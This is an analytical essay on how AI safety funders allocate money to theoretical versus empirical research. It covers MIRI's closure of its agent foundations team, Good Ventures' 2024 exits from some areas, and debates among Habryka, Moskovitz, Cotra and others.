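Total funding has meanwhile grown a lot. Coefficient Giving made about $400M in public grants for AI safety in 2025 and is estimated to make about $1B in 2026. These sums cover the whole field, including policy and training. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60M in 2025 and may direct $350M in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may give $250M in 2026.

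Private grants for AI safety, including those from smaller funders, were about $550M in 2025 and may reach $1.8B in 2026. Both totals are rough, because some funders give money to others and parts of the 2026 figure are extrapolations. SFF, the private funder with the clearest record of supporting agent foundations, expects to give $20M to $40M in 2026, about as much as in 2025. Its share of the total would therefore fall from about 6% to about 2%.

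A cautious estimate of theory funding in 2025 includes only SFF's agent foundations grants and Open Philanthropy's grant to the University of Texas, which total $3.3M, or 0.6% of private AI safety grants. A generous estimate uses the *Shallow review*'s upper figure of 73 theorists. If each were paid at the top of Timaeus's advertised range, and the ratio of expenses to wages were the same as MIRI's, each would cost about $256,000 a year, for a total of $19M, or 3.4%. Agent foundations alone received at least 0.3%, and in practice somewhat more, because Coefficient Giving also helps to fund Kosoy's agenda. Including company spending in the total would lower all these percentages, while including the British programmes would probably raise them.

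Theory's share in 2026 depends mainly on how much of Resolution's funding counts as theory. Its firm $108M from Coefficient Giving is more than five times the generous estimate for all theory funding in 2025. Assuming other theory funding stays at its 2025 level, theory's share of the expected $1.8B in private AI safety grants is 0.2% to 1% if none of the $108M counts, 3% to 4% if half does, and could reach 7% if all of it does.

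## Did funders defund theory?

No major funder is known to have announced that it would stop paying for theoretical research. Theory's biggest single loss was the closure of MIRI's agent foundations team in 2024, which MIRI itself chose while it still had plenty of money. But funders can also defund a field without announcing it. There is some evidence that they have refused to support people who work on theory, and a good deal of evidence that they choose experiments over theory whenever they have the choice.

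### MIRI closed its own team

MIRI first lost faith in its newer research. From 2017 to 2020 its main effort was the engineering-heavy programme that Soares had described in 2018. In December 2020 he wrote that the programme had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. For the next two years MIRI supported both this programme and agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan.

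In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He said MIRI would probably now put policy and communications before research, because its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and had seen the public and policymakers take warnings about AI more seriously than they expected. He still planned to continue MIRI's alignment research and expand the research team. One staff member added a dissent, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help it produce theoretical frameworks for regulators.

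Within six months the agent foundations team was leaving MIRI. The June 2024 newsletter said that Scott Garrabrant and the others would go at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and championed it, but as AI advanced, they had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds and MIRI as its legal host, as MIRI had been for AI Impacts. They decided against both.

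Donors do not seem to have forced MIRI's decision. In December 2024, MIRI explained that it had not needed a formal fundraiser since 2019 because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and its reduced research ambitions. It had reserves for just over two years. It worried instead about how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for communications and policy.

Some readers of the newsletter thought the closure made little sense even given MIRI's own goals. MIRI wanted governments to halt development of the most advanced AI, and one reader asked why it would not support research that could use the extra time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Bensinger himself thought it was good that such work existed.

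Abram Demski, who had worked on tiling agents at MIRI, described the aftermath in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024). He had spent much of the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the closure, and then on job and grant applications. After a little over a month out of work, he had not found funding, so he set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pay monthly. A reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at the highest tier then offered to earn a salary. People inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same research anyway, and he expected to do so.

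The team did not re-form elsewhere. Supporters created a network called AFFINE, which applied to SFF on behalf of several former members but received relatively little. The researchers mostly kept applying for money separately. One supporter had drafted an open letter against the closure, but came to think the researchers would be better off in their own organisation than in one that had lost hope in their work. Nobody had managed to build such an organisation. Other donors had not stopped funding the team, but they did not replace MIRI's support.

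### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024, the same month that MIRI's team left, Good Ventures announced that it would exit "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, take on no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not leaving any whole programme and generally planned to keep increasing grants in its existing areas. It said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many areas. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

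Under these limits, Good Ventures could have stopped funding theory altogether. Open Philanthropy gave about $46M to AI safety in 2023, so a cut of just under 10% could have been nearly $4.6M a year. Even its largest grant to MIRI was smaller, at $7.7M over two years, or about $3.9M a year.

The exits that became known are better evidence, and theory is not among them. Good Ventures did not publish a list, but Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said that it would not fund research on whether digital minds might matter morally. Readers of the announcement added wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and, less certainly, gene editing. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, confirmed in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI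 policy advocacy.

Good Ventures partly reversed the policy in 2025. On 1 October Berger reported that it was now open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, case by case. Macrostrategy is the closest of these to theory. Berger did not think the reversal was a big change in practice, because Open Philanthropy was increasingly working with other donors.

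### Were theorists excluded?

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety. He argued that the announcement was misleading because, if a funder merely leaves an area, a group that works in several areas should still be able to get money for the others. According to Habryka, Good Ventures had instead ruled out groups entirely because of their associations or one part of their work. His examples included Lightcone and the educational programmes SPARC and ESPR. He said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the policy to him.

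In another discussion in 2024, Habryka listed people and organisations that he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they considered most important. The list included MIRI, Yudkowsky, Garrabrant and Demski, and he would have been very surprised if John Wentworth's theoretical work could get funding. Habryka called the comment speculation about "adversarial and somewhat deceptive PR optimization". He warned that he was more likely to be wrong here than on subjects with clearer evidence, though he was quite confident of the broad trends. He also had a stake in the argument, because he headed a group that had lost access to the money.

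Habryka's list is not specific to theory. It also includes the economist Robin Hanson, the essayist Gwern and several community-building groups. Most of the names share a connection to the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in clear thinking and in risks from AI. Agent foundations came out of the same network. MIRI helped build it from about 2006 to 2012 and took up agent foundations in 2013. If Good Ventures wanted to distance itself from the rationality community, agent foundations would be affected more than most research, even if nobody objected to the mathematics.

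Moskovitz did want that distance. He replied to Habryka at length under the announcement, but discussed the general policy rather than individual theorists. He asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing him because he felt that readers kept misrepresenting his views. He wrote of the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore". He had first tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but his initial impressions did not reliably predict which grants he would later regret, so he concluded that the solution had to be in "broad strokes". He also acknowledged that his decisions had a "chilling effect", which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce.

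The two disagreed about the motive. Habryka suspected that Moskovitz was mainly worried about his reputation and about funding anything "weird". Moskovitz at first called this basically right, but withdrew the remark when readers took it to be only about public relations. He said that his attention, energy and political influence were also limited, more so than his money. He gave the example of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many locals blamed Moskovitz, although the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for the district attorney. He said that Good Ventures would still fund "a lot of weird things" and that AI safety deserved more of its attention.

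Berger agreed with Habryka that Open Philanthropy would now be unable to make a "non-trivial" share of its most valuable grants, but thought it was a matter of judgement whether the change was "huge". Habryka repeated his criticisms on the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He added that a project now had to be obviously safe for Good Ventures' reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with the foundation to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response.

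A missing grant is weak evidence that a funder excluded a group, as the case of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) shows. Habryka listed ARC among the groups that Open Philanthropy was no longer funding, but said ARC had mostly been avoiding the money because of a conflict of interest. Its founder, Paul Christiano, is married to Ajeya Cotra, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC before and would again, depending partly on whether ARC could use more money.

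Since then, Coefficient Giving has helped fund Kosoy's work and made its large grant to Resolution, which is interested in agent foundations. It therefore has no general ban on theory. This doesn't show whether Garrabrant or Demski could have got a grant in 2024. Habryka's claim about them was a prediction, and he did not describe either of them applying and being refused.

### The preference for experiments

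Open Philanthropy's preference for experiments is easier to establish, and it predates the 2024 announcement. Cotra defended it in a 2022 LessWrong discussion. She expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to prevent an AI takeover to be empirical. She was sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she had seen, with the main exception of ARC's, where she noted her own conflict of interest. Among researchers who shared her view of the problem, she tended to be more excited about those doing experiments.

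Habryka replied that five years of empirical alignment research had mainly made AI more capable, with almost no progress on alignment. He also asked how Cotra could be unexcited about theory when theorists had discovered the problem and explained why it was hard. She agreed that this early work had been very valuable, but distinguished drawing attention to a problem from trying to solve it. She put logical induction in the second category and thought it much less valuable. She compared the pioneers to the founder of a company that has grown large, who typically ends up with about 10% of the shares.

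Cotra admitted she found little of the existing empirical work exciting. But she thought an experiment could be useful even if its results weren't surprising. For example, researchers might train AI systems to point out dangers in each other's answers. The first papers would probably be dull, but AI companies would gain skills and tools they could build on. Eventually their staff might catch problems they would otherwise have missed. Models could then become more capable before they became dangerous, and help with alignment research in the meantime. She wasn't sure how well current projects were doing at this.

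Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also noted a trend among large funders away from both agent foundations and interpretability in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). Most interpretability is empirical, so a preference for experiments over theory can't explain the whole trend. Kidd described the shift as a move towards applied research, or towards basic research that is useful for governance, such as evaluations. That fits Barnes's finding that most of Open Philanthropy's technical grant money in 2024 went to evaluations.

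Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 partly because he wanted someone to support speculative research, and he worried that PIBBSS was drifting towards mainstream interpretability. But its leaders had doubts about pure theory. Nora Ammann, a co-founder, said she had seen many intriguing theoretical ideas come to nothing because the researchers had no way to tell whether they were making progress. She wanted projects to start from theory and then find ways to test it. When Lucas Teixeira, the research director, argued for quick feedback from present-day AI systems, Adam Scholl objected that Darwin, Carnot and Shannon had not worked that way. Teixeira doubted this, at least for Carnot and Shannon, who he thought must have learned from the machines of their day.

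Wentworth thinks funders favour easy problems even if nobody intends it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers with short grants. Alice spends a few months on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate and produces some modest but tangible results, so funders keep paying him to continue. It is easier to see that Bob is producing something than to measure whether his work makes human extinction less likely. Wentworth thinks that as this happens across the field, most people end up working on problems where progress is easy to see.

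Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones. A critic who later reviewed the essay thought they often were, and that much of what Wentworth complained about was sensible prioritisation. The reviewer also pointed out that the field was growing every year, including many approaches to agent foundations. Another commenter argued that theorists can also choose convenient problems, by studying simplified models that leave out the details of real AI systems and then treating the precision of the mathematics as evidence that it applies. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought it silly to dismiss mainstream alignment research wholesale.

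Another critic argued that Open Philanthropy's own strategy depended on theory. In the critic's account, the funder was counting on AI systems of roughly human ability to help solve alignment for more powerful successors. But people can't safely hand the problem to those systems until they understand it well enough to ask the right questions and recognise a good answer, which takes mathematics and philosophy. The critic knew two people who had more or less burned out doing empirical work they thought was useless, because the jobs were there. A dominant funder can also give other donors the impression that it has technical research covered. Open Philanthropy accepted part of this argument in its 2025 call for proposals.

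### Too few grantmakers

A more mundane explanation for some of the missing grants is a shortage of grantmakers. Favaloro said that Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire and that he was building a new team to supplement Cotra's work. In 2025 the organisation, now Coefficient Giving, admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that AI advances were making technical safety work more valuable. It said it was "playing catch-up" and was glad that other funders had stepped in earlier. Even now, only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, by one recent estimate.

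This shortage held back both experiments and theory, but it probably hurt theory more because theory is harder to judge. Even Open Philanthropy's elaborate 2016 review of MIRI's research ended in a partly tentative verdict. Kidd wanted more money to go to speculative basic research, but he did not know how to evaluate it himself and said he would rather defer to experts.
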